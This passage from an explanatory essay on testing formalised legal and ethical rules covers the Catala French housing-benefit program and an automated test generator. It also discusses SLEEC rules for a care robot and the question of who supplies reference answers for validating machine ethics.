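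The largest program they tested calculates French housing benefits and has 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. The tool generated 186,390 test cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes. It found one conflict, which arises when someone claims a benefit for a bedroom shared with roommates. One exception covers shared flats, another covers single rented rooms, and both apply. Denis Merigoux, one of Catala's creators, had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it. They considered the situation unlikely and gave no interpretation, so the program still stops with an error in this case.

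One known conflict is little evidence of how many faults the tool can find, so Goutagny and colleagues also planted 20 in the housing program by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing a condition. The tool found all 20, in 0.55 seconds on average. This is a strong result for the kinds of fault that make a program stop. But if a programmer typed 15% where the law specifies 10%, the program would run normally and return the wrong amount, and the tool would report no error.

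To find wrong amounts, a lawyer has to work out the correct answer for each test case. At five minutes each, 186,390 cases would take about 15,500 hours. Goutagny and colleagues make the cases easier to check by choosing round numbers where they can. In a smaller version of the housing test, 87% of the cases used amounts in multiples of 100. But lawyers would still have to work from a sample, which may leave out a rare combination that produces a wrong amount.

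The tool also only partly supports dates and lists. It can run a program that adds a month to a date, but it does not search for other dates that would change the result. A mistake that affects only claimants born on the 31st could therefore go unnoticed. Some of the households it generates cannot exist, such as overseas households in a housing zone that contains no overseas territory, and someone who knows the law has to exclude them.

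### What a clean result leaves open

When one of these checkers reports no errors, the rules as written don't conflict in the ways it searched for, or they never leave a household without a result. The rules may still misstate the norm. The medication model passed its structural checks even though it left out the long-term consequences, and shortening ALMI's ban removed a conflict by weakening a refusal.

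Some checks come closer to testing the norm's purpose, but only if somebody has written that purpose down. LEGOS-SLEEC can detect that ALMI's rules never let the robot call for help when a user is unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot assent. It finds this fault only if people have specified that the robot should be able to help an unresponsive user. Most of the faults in the nine systems were cases of insufficiency, which the tool also finds by comparing the rules with a list of concerns that people supply.

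*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) states that verification needs precise, consistent and complete requirements, but that people find it very hard to formulate what seems obviously reasonable to them. Tracing each rule to the value it serves may help. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network of body-worn medical sensors by stating values as goals and deriving SLEEC rules from them. A reviewer can then check whether a repaired rule still serves its goal.

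Checks on the rules also do not test whether the machine assigns the correct truth values to the atoms. The repair for unconscious users adds the condition that the user is responsive, so ALMI has to ask whether she is all right and recognize a reply. If it mistakes the television for her voice, it will follow a verified rule and fail to call for help. Only tests of the whole machine can find such errors.

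### Who decides what the right answer is

Validation needs reference answers, which Dyoub and Lisi say could come from ordinary people, domain experts or legal standards. The answers for the patient who refuses medicine would probably differ from source to source. Their model, which they developed with domain experts, has the robot try again immediately when the risk is high. A lawyer might object that a competent adult has the right to refuse treatment however ill she is, and that a robot that keeps asking puts pressure on her. If that lawyer had supplied the reference answers, the model would have failed validation.

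Disagreement within one profession causes the same difficulty. Anderson and colleagues have proposed an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers match those of an ethicist. The result can then depend on which ethicist the testers ask. A majority vote hides this disagreement. If six nurses would accept a patient's refusal and four would try again, a test that requires acceptance treats the other four as mistaken.

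It seems better to keep the individual answers and use them in two ways. Where nearly everyone agrees, a different answer from the machine is probably an error. Where people are split, testers can check whether the machine refers the case to a person or follows a choice that someone with authority has made and explained. Testing only the cases people agree on is not enough, because these are usually clear cases and, as in the Queensland driver study, reveal little about where a threshold should be.

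The right authority depends on the question. Doctors can estimate the risk of a missed dose, but a court or responsible public body must answer questions about a legal norm. That body may decline to answer, as the French authorities did about shared bedrooms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* calls for methods that help stakeholders negotiate a ranking of values and decide when a set of rules is sufficient. The paper treats cancelling the project as a valid outcome if they cannot agree.

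Engineers should first check that the reference answers are consistent with each other, no matter who supplies them. In the case of the refused medicine, this check would have taken two multiplications, and engineers would have sent the required value of 0.70 back to the expert before anyone searched the robot's rules for a mistake.
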